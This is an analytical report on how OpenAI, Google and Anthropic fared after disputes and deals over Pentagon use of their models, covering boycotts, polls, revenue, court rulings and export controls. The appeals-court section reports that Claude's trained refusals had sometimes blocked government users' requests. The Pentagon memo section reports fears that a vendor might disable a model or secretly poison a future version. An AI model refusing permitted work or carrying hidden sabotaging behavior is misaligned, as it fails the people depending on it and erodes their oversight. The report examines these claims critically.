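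Claude was already climbing the rankings in Apple's app store before OpenAI's deal, so the deal cannot explain that rise. Claude ranked 124th on January 28 and had reached roughly the top 30 by February 22. The dispute with the Pentagon was already public by then and may have helped.

The boycott campaign QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action by early March, according to Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. Its later figure of 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of their boycott, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

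But a very small boycott could still have cost OpenAI more than the contract earned. The deal was expected to bring in only millions of dollars over 15 months. Suppose it brought in $30 million, and that each subscriber who left would have paid $20 a month:

$30 million ÷ (15 months × $20) = 100,000 subscribers

That is 4 percent of the people QuitGPT counted, and 0.2 percent of the more than 50 million consumers who were paying for ChatGPT in late February. OpenAI could easily have lost that many without the loss showing in its results.

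### OpenAI kept growing

*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by early December. That is a third more than at the time of the deal. Paying subscriptions passed 100 million, though this total includes business plans and February's total of 50 million did not.

ChatGPT's growth did slow in the spring. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* reported that it gained about 700 million weekly users in the year and a half before the deal, or roughly 39 million a month. From late February to late July, it added about 20 million a month. The pace then recovered to nearly 50 million a month through early December.

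The Pentagon deal might explain part of the slow growth in the spring, but growth had already slowed in the fall of 2025, after users reacted badly to GPT-5 and competition increased. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reported that OpenAI reached a billion users seven months after its target of the end of 2025. It had therefore missed the target two months before it signed with the Pentagon.

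OpenAI's revenue shows even less sign of damage. It passed $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 50 percent from the second, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın üç aylık geliri ilk kez 10 milyar doları aştı* (2026). Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, credited new models and work products, including its coding tool, for the growth in July (Quartz, 2026). Annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, and quarterly results fell nearly 20 percent short of the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A boycott in March is unlikely to have caused a pause that began after such a strong summer.

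Anthropic grew much faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its run-rate revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, when OpenAI's was about $21 billion. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Anthropic's at about $81 billion by that date. The run rate had already more than doubled, to $19 billion, by early March, so customers drawn by Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon can't have started the boom, though they may have added to it later.

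These are worldwide totals, and the protest was strongest in the United States. OpenAI could have permanently lost some American users while gaining more in other countries. It might also have grown faster without the deal. The evidence rules out a lasting collapse in users but not a lasting loss of a few percent.

Damage to OpenAI's reputation may also outlast the damage to its sales. In an Axios Harris poll published in May 2026, Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in America, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than Democrats, compared with a gap of 1 point in 2024. The Pentagon deal can't explain all of this, because the gap also widened for companies such as Nvidia and TikTok, and OpenAI had associated itself with President Trump a year earlier through Stargate. Anthropic's high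 rank is also hard to attribute to its refusal, because The Washington Times (2026) noted that the company was new to the poll, so there is no earlier score for comparison.

### Google got less criticism for looser terms

If users and staff judged these deals mainly by their terms, Google should have suffered more than OpenAI. Google's contract says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this wording doesn't legally bind the Pentagon. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to give at least some guarantee against surveillance.

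Yet Google's deal attracted less public attention and less debate inside the company. Google announced little, and it signed two months after OpenAI, when such deals were no longer shocking. Nor was it stepping in for a rival the government had just punished, as OpenAI had done with Anthropic that February. The DeepMind researcher thought management hoped people had moved on and would accept such contracts as normal.

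The reputational cost seems to fall mostly on the lab that signs first or most visibly. A lab that waits can get a similar contract with less trouble, which weakens the case for rushing to be an early supplier. Labs also have a reason to keep quiet about their terms. OpenAI published some of its contract and then had to defend the wording in public, while many of Google's employees never learned that a contract existed.

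### Surveillance worries more people than military operations

OpenAI had been working for civilian agencies and the Pentagon since 2025, but the surge in uninstalls came only with the classified agreement. People were apparently reacting to what the military might do with the model.

Surveillance is particularly sensitive for a company that sells to the public, because the people being watched could be its own customers. A drone maker doesn't have this problem because it sells to few private individuals. Many users tell ChatGPT about their health, money and relationships. OpenAI's contract didn't give the Pentagon those conversations, but a user who hears "ChatGPT" and "surveillance" in the same news report may not realize that.

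A poll published in March 2026 by Demand Progress, an advocacy group, found that 53 percent of voters thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations. Sixty-six percent, including 52 percent of Republicans, said the same about access for analyzing Americans' personal data. The group opposes both uses, and its questions may have encouraged agreement. The 13-point difference is more reliable than either figure, because the same people answered both questions.

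### Refusing the Pentagon also has a price

A lab that refuses military uses can lose goodwill too. President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" just before it lost its Pentagon contract, and a Pentagon official accused the company of "personal vendettas", according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). A federal judge later found that the Pentagon had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026).

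Some voters also thought Anthropic was wrong. One independent told pollsters that a company shouldn't accept $200 million of public money and then decide how the government may use the technology. (The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million at signing.) A Republican compared Anthropic to a fork maker that tells its customers which hand to use.

Three national polls measured how common such views were. A survey for the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) took place on February 25, two days before the expulsion. YouGov (2026) polled for The Economist from March 6 to 9. Change Research polled from March 8 to 12 for its report *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and, unlike the other two pollsters, asked people to choose between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth by name.

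| Poll | Sample | For company limits, or Anthropic | For full military access, or Hegseth | Republicans for limits, or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 adults | 53% | 29% | 43% |
| YouGov | 1,563 adult citizens | 44% | 25% | 24% |
| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters | 47% | 31% | 14% |

All three polls found more support for the company's side than for the Pentagon's, but Republican support was much lower in the two later ones. The President's attack may have turned Republicans against the company's side, but the polls also asked different questions, and naming Hegseth probably affected the answers. When Change Research asked a general question that named neither side, only 17 percent of voters said the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agreed. Another 23 percent wanted the company and the military to compromise.

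More voters from military families sided with Anthropic (44 percent) than with Hegseth (35 percent). The company also had some admirers on the right. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a senior fellow at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute praised it for standing up to the government. By May, Republicans and Democrats gave Anthropic nearly the same score in the Harris reputation poll. Many Republicans apparently disagreed with its stand in March without thinking badly of the company as a whole.

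The opinions of likely customers matter more to a lab than those of the whole country. YouGov found that 28 percent of very conservative Americans use AI regularly, compared with 18 percent of very liberal ones. People who expect AI to benefit society were almost evenly divided: 40 percent favored company limits and 45 percent favored letting the military use the tools however it wants. National polls may therefore exaggerate how many paying users a military contract would drive away. However, the staff letters suggest that many of a lab's researchers want firm limits.

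None of the three polls covered a lab that refuses all military work. Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon for a year and objected to only two uses, so people who supported it in March were supporting a military supplier that set limits. A lab that turned down all defense work, as Google's employees wanted in 2018, might have much less public support.

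## Dependence on government favor

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it risked more from officials' power over their suppliers than from criticism by voters and politicians. Once a lab has spent years becoming a federal supplier, officials can demand new terms by threatening to take its government business away. They can also hurt a supplier in ways that no ordinary customer can.

### Hold-up and the obsolescing bargain

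Economists call it "hold-up" when a customer or supplier demands new terms after the other side has committed itself. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained in 1978 that the danger arises when an investment is worth much more inside the relationship than outside it.

Suppose a lab spends $10 million to build a version of its model for one agency's classified network. The agency plans to pay $1 million a month for two years, and running the service costs the lab $400,000 a month. The lab therefore expects to collect, after running costs:

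24 × ($1 million − $400,000) = $14.4 million

That covers the investment and leaves a profit of $4.4 million. Once the lab has spent the $10 million, the agency offers only $600,000 a month. It can do this because government customers can usually cancel a contract for their own convenience. The lab would never have agreed to that price at the start, since it would collect only $4.8 million toward a $10 million cost. But nobody else can use the classified version, so the lab now accepts the $4.8 million rather than get nothing.

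The agency can also leave the price unchanged and demand a new clause. The lab would then lose $14.4 million by walking away, so a lab that cared only about money would accept any clause that cost it less than that.

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, described a political version in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. He studied foreign mining and oil companies in developing countries. Before a company invested, the government wanted its money and expertise and offered generous terms. Once the company had dug the mine, the mine couldn't be moved, and the government could raise taxes, rewrite the contract or seize the property. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain". Also in 1971, Chile nationalized its large copper mines, which American companies had built.

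In a 1987 study, Stephen Kobrin found little sign of this pattern in manufacturing, because manufacturers kept bringing in new technology that the host country wanted. A frontier lab resembles both a mining company and a manufacturer. The data centers it uses are as hard to move as a mine, but its models go out of date within months, and a government that drives it away loses access to the lab's next model.

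The American government also regulates the labs, so its power over them depends little on how much it buys. The Pentagon committed about $2 million to Anthropic when it signed the July 2025 agreement. Anthropic estimated that the measures of February and March 2026 could have cost it billions of dollars in that year alone.

### The Pentagon asked for new terms after Anthropic had committed itself

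Anthropic's restrictions predated the dispute. Its rules for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But they had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon was working under those limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, approved Claude for sensitive unclassified data in June 2025, and signed the agreement a month later. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military was using Claude.

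In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, and the Pentagon asked for the any-lawful-use term. Anthropic had already trained special models and gone through 18 months of vetting, so the timing fits hold-up theory. The Pentagon was also vulnerable, because Claude was still the only model on its classified systems in February 2026.

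From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft wording. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives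 the President power over companies whose products the military needs.

Those threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. They make sense together as bargaining tactics, because both made the consequences of refusing worse than losing a contract. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

### Orders on social media, then two formal designations

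The President posted his order to all agencies on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed. Just over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude for payroll. He also made a hold-up complaint of his own, with the lab as the side making demands, when he wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

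The formal designations followed on March 3, under two laws. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority over cases under the newer law. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the older law is narrower and was written for the Pentagon, while the newer one applies across federal procurement.

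| | Pentagon supply-chain law (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, March 26 | Request for a pause refused, April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25, by 2–1 |

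The March injunction in the San Francisco case suspended the President's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, along with the Section 3252 designation. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that GSA put Anthropic's products back on its purchasing lists on April 3. The designation challenged in Washington stayed in force throughout. In refusing to pause it, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

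### The Pentagon's argument

Amodei and the Pentagon agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The Pentagon concluded from this that the contract should not include a supplier's own limits. On this view, Congress and the courts already decide which surveillance and weapons are legal, so a company that adds its own rules is forbidding something that elected officials have allowed.

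Michael also gave practical reasons. He said that in the December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Few commanders would want to wait for a software company's permission. He also reported that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael took the episode as a warning about future ones.

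Michael then made a technical argument in a four-page memo of March 2, which became the basis for the designations. He wrote that AI models are opaque, so the Pentagon can't fully inspect what a supplier has trained them to do. If Anthropic thought the military had crossed one of its limits, he argued, the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He wrote that this risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press.

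Thayer (2026) made a more moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He said that a company is free to criticize the government or turn down its business, but that a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about what will work.

All of this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Nobody in either case disputed its right to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help. The courts had to decide whether the government could also treat a disagreement over terms as a security threat.

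### The August ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, found that the facts didn't support Michael's memo. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it on military systems. The model then stays as it is until they approve a replacement, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts. The government's lawyers offered no evidence to the contrary. They dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

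Trust was the only remaining reason to single out Anthropic, and Lin traced the distrust to what the company had said in public. Nobody had called its restrictions a security risk in the two years they had been in place, and the private emails were respectful. Hegseth raised a designation only after the press had covered the dispute, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech.

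The government replied that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that, in another filing, the government had said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Signing the new term would therefore not have removed the supposed danger, so the refusal to sign was not enough to explain the designation.

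Officials had also acted as if they weren't afraid of Claude. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it.

Lin found faults in the procedure too. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote this one. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, when it could easily have corrected his account of how Claude works. Lin also held that Section 3252 covers hostile actors who sabotage or subvert military systems, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban his contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

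In court, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

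### The September ruling for the Pentagon

Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, over a dissent from Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that this language is aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, not at an American company that openly states its terms.

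The majority read the words more broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, the law can apply to a supplier without a bad motive, because what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The wording partly supports this reading, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

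The majority then applied the definition to Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. Katsas called it "deeply sobering" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that the President and the Secretary must balance such risks, and the majority gave the two officials' national security assessment extra deference.

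On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. The 2018 law normally requires a warning first but allows immediate action in urgent cases, and Anthropic was able to ask the Pentagon to reconsider.

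Henderson used the same methods of interpretation, along with the law's history in Congress, and concluded that it covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had not deceived anyone, since its limits were written in the contract. She also warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is able and willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

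The judges in the two cases partly answered different questions. Lin looked at whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, and the evidence clearly showed that it couldn't. The majority also worried about refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude before delivery. Those refusals could fail a soldier even if Anthropic had no way to interfere later, so Lin's technical findings don't undermine this part of the ruling.

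But there was little evidence that refusals had caused trouble. In the best-documented case, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the government version. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If opacity and trained refusals are enough to justify a supply-risk label, the Pentagon could use the same law against OpenAI or Google after its next disagreement with them.

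The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" helps explain why one designation survived in court and the other did not, but it doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Both considered the same months of negotiation and insults, but Lin saw punishment for criticism, while the majority saw a failed contract.

### The request for rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's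 own words described a different kind of threat.

Courts of appeals rarely grant these requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. When he made that prediction on November 20, the petition was undecided and the designation remained in force.

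The designation's legal reach is fairly small. Contractors can't use Claude in Pentagon work on covered systems, but they can use it for everything else, as JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in the spring. Many may not want to bother with the distinction. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that gets most of its income from the Pentagon could easily decide that a slightly better coding tool isn't worth a compliance problem.

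### Forecast losses and later results

Anthropic's executives had to estimate the damage in March, when nobody knew how long the measures would last. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about them, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the FDA.

| What Anthropic expected or feared in March 2026 | What happened later |
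|---|---|
| Loss of more than $150 million in annual revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | The Pentagon finished removing Claude in October |
| Loss of more than $500 million in annual revenue from the whole public sector | Civilian access returned in April, and weekly users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and late October |
| Loss of 50 to 100 percent of revenue from defense contractors and similar clients | The courts left them free to use Claude outside covered Pentagon work |
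| Loss of multiple billions of dollars of total revenue in 2026 | Run-rate revenue rose from $19 billion in March to $47 billion in May and $81 billion in October |

The government argued that Anthropic's revenue growth showed it had suffered no real harm. Lin gave this argument little weight because the growth came after her injunction had suspended most of the measures. The forecast was for a year in which the President's order and the ban on commercial dealings stayed in force. They were in force for only four weeks, so later results can't show whether the forecast was right.

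Anthropic's revenue growth also can't show how many sales the company lost because of the dispute. Suppose it lost $3 billion in sales between March and December 2026, or $300 million a month, which is $3.6 billion at an annual rate. Its run-rate revenue grew by about $6 billion a month between May and the end of October, so the loss would have set growth back by less than three weeks, too little for an outsider to notice in the totals.

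The dispute also brought Anthropic some paying app users, so the company may have gained overall even if it lost contracts it would otherwise have won.

The easiest loss to identify is the Pentagon revenue, but even losing all $150 million a year of it would reduce Anthropic's October run-rate by only about 0.2 percent. Losses among contractors were probably larger, but it is unclear by how much. According to Reuters, Anthropic was still claiming in September that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Its lawsuit gave it a reason to claim large losses, and the easing of the measures in April makes a total that high harder to believe.

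The same four weeks could have put a smaller lab out of business. A startup with $40 million in revenue and a few months of cash might lose its next funding round while it waited for a hearing.

### The export order of June 2026

The most abrupt government intervention was unrelated to any contract. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by turning off both models for every customer, including Americans.

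Turning the models off was the quickest way to be sure of obeying the order, because an online service rarely knows its users' citizenship. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A bank in New York, for example, would have had to check its programmers' nationalities before letting them log in.

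Such an order can quickly cost a company more than losing a contract. If the new models added 15 percent to Anthropic's sales, as assumed earlier for a delayed release, each week without them would cost about $135 million at the May run-rate. In little more than a week, the company would lose as much as it had hoped to earn from the Pentagon in a year.

The order came while Anthropic was suing the government, which suggests but doesn't prove that the order was another punishment. Officials also had a plausible security reason to restrict the new model, because its predecessor, Mythos, had already caused alarm with its hacking skills.

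Officials could have issued the same order to a lab that had never sold to an agency, but the supply-chain dispute grew out of a sale. If Claude had never been on military systems, the Pentagon would have had no contract terms to fight over and nothing to remove. An American lab that avoids government customers can therefore avoid quarrels over military use, but not export controls or antitrust cases.

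Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about selective enforcement, in which officials apply a rule to one company and overlook the same conduct by others. It also mentions the risk of nationalization, without predicting it. Selective enforcement deserves more weight, because a federal judge had found two months before the prospectus that the government retaliated against Anthropic.

### Whether other labs gave way

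Lin thought the President and Hegseth wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Making an example of one company works by frightening others, so the damage includes how the other labs behave in response.

OpenAI and Google moved toward the contract terms the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses in its replacement agreement, and Google did the same two months later. Both labs knew what had happened to Anthropic when it refused. But they also wanted the work Anthropic had lost, and would have accepted much the same terms even if they hadn't feared similar treatment.

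Google dropped its ban on weapons work a year before the government punished Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain that change. Google may still have wanted to please a new administration or to compete for defense contracts.

Washington has also tried to influence the models' output. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. That fall, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political bias in their models. The tests are weak evidence that either lab changed its product to keep federal business, because an evenhanded chatbot is useful to customers of all political views and Anthropic had worked on reducing bias before the order.

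The labs' conduct in court is more suggestive. Dozens of groups and individuals filed briefs supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, including former judges, retired officers and Catholic theologians. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed one too, but "in their personal capacities". No other frontier lab filed under its own name, although the ruling could expose all of them to the same treatment. Caution toward the Pentagon is one possible reason, but companies also don't often help a competitor in court. Trade associations did support Anthropic, telling the San Francisco court that their members feared similar action without any findings or process, and that some had to rebuild their products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

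Fear of losing government favor has not stopped the labs from speaking out on policy. Altman quickly backed Amodei's call for slower AI development in September, when the administration wanted to move fast. Anthropic has continued to criticize and lobby. If the labs are holding back, they seem to do so mostly on the military's use of their models, where they have contracts to lose.

Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions during the negotiations before refusing to drop the last two. After its expulsion, it put substantial resources into securing critical software with Mythos, at no cost to its national security customers. The restrictions it dropped are better evidence of how a government customer changes a lab's rules than the two the public remembers it keeping, because it dropped them before anyone had threatened to punish it.

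### What protects a lab

The simplest protection against hold-up is to have the customer pay for anything only it can use. In the invented example, the agency had power over the lab because the lab had already spent $10 million on the classified version. If the agency had paid for that version, the lab could have turned down the new terms without losing its investment. The July 2025 agreements help a little, since the Pentagon pays for development in stages, but a lab must still build a government sales team and go through the vetting before the first payment.

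Having many other customers also makes it easier to refuse the government. Anthropic could afford to give up government sales because they were a small part of its revenue, while a drone maker that sells 80 percent of its products to the Pentagon could not.

Commercial customers protect a lab less when they depend on the Pentagon themselves. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell to the military. If those companies had taken Hegseth's ban literally, they would have had to stop selling Claude. Anthropic would also have had trouble finding computing power, since it rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX. The government backed away from the broad ban in court, and the suppliers kept working with Anthropic. But the ban had threatened much more of the company's business than its small government revenue.

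Sales to several governments help even less. A contract with Britain or Japan could replace some lost American revenue, but it can't exempt a company in San Francisco from an American export order. Like Vernon's mining companies, a frontier lab can't realistically threaten to move abroad, because its staff and most of its computing power are in the United States.

Courts gave Anthropic its most effective protection. It sued on March 9 and won an injunction 17 days later, before most customers had to decide whether to leave. The injunction restored its access to civilian agencies and suspended the ban on commercial dealings. But no court made the Pentagon keep using Claude, and by the time Lin issued her final ruling in August, the military had moved most of its work to other models. If the full D.C. Circuit leaves the September ruling in place, future suppliers will have a weaker case than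 Anthropic did when it sued.

Finally, a lab can keep making something the government wants. This protected the manufacturers in Kobrin's research, and it seems to have worked for Anthropic too. Amodei was discussing Mythos with senior White House officials less than two months after the President wrote that the country would never do business with Anthropic again. But if the government can't do without a model, officials might try to take it by force. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act when Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, and the Pentagon could let Anthropic go once it had other models.
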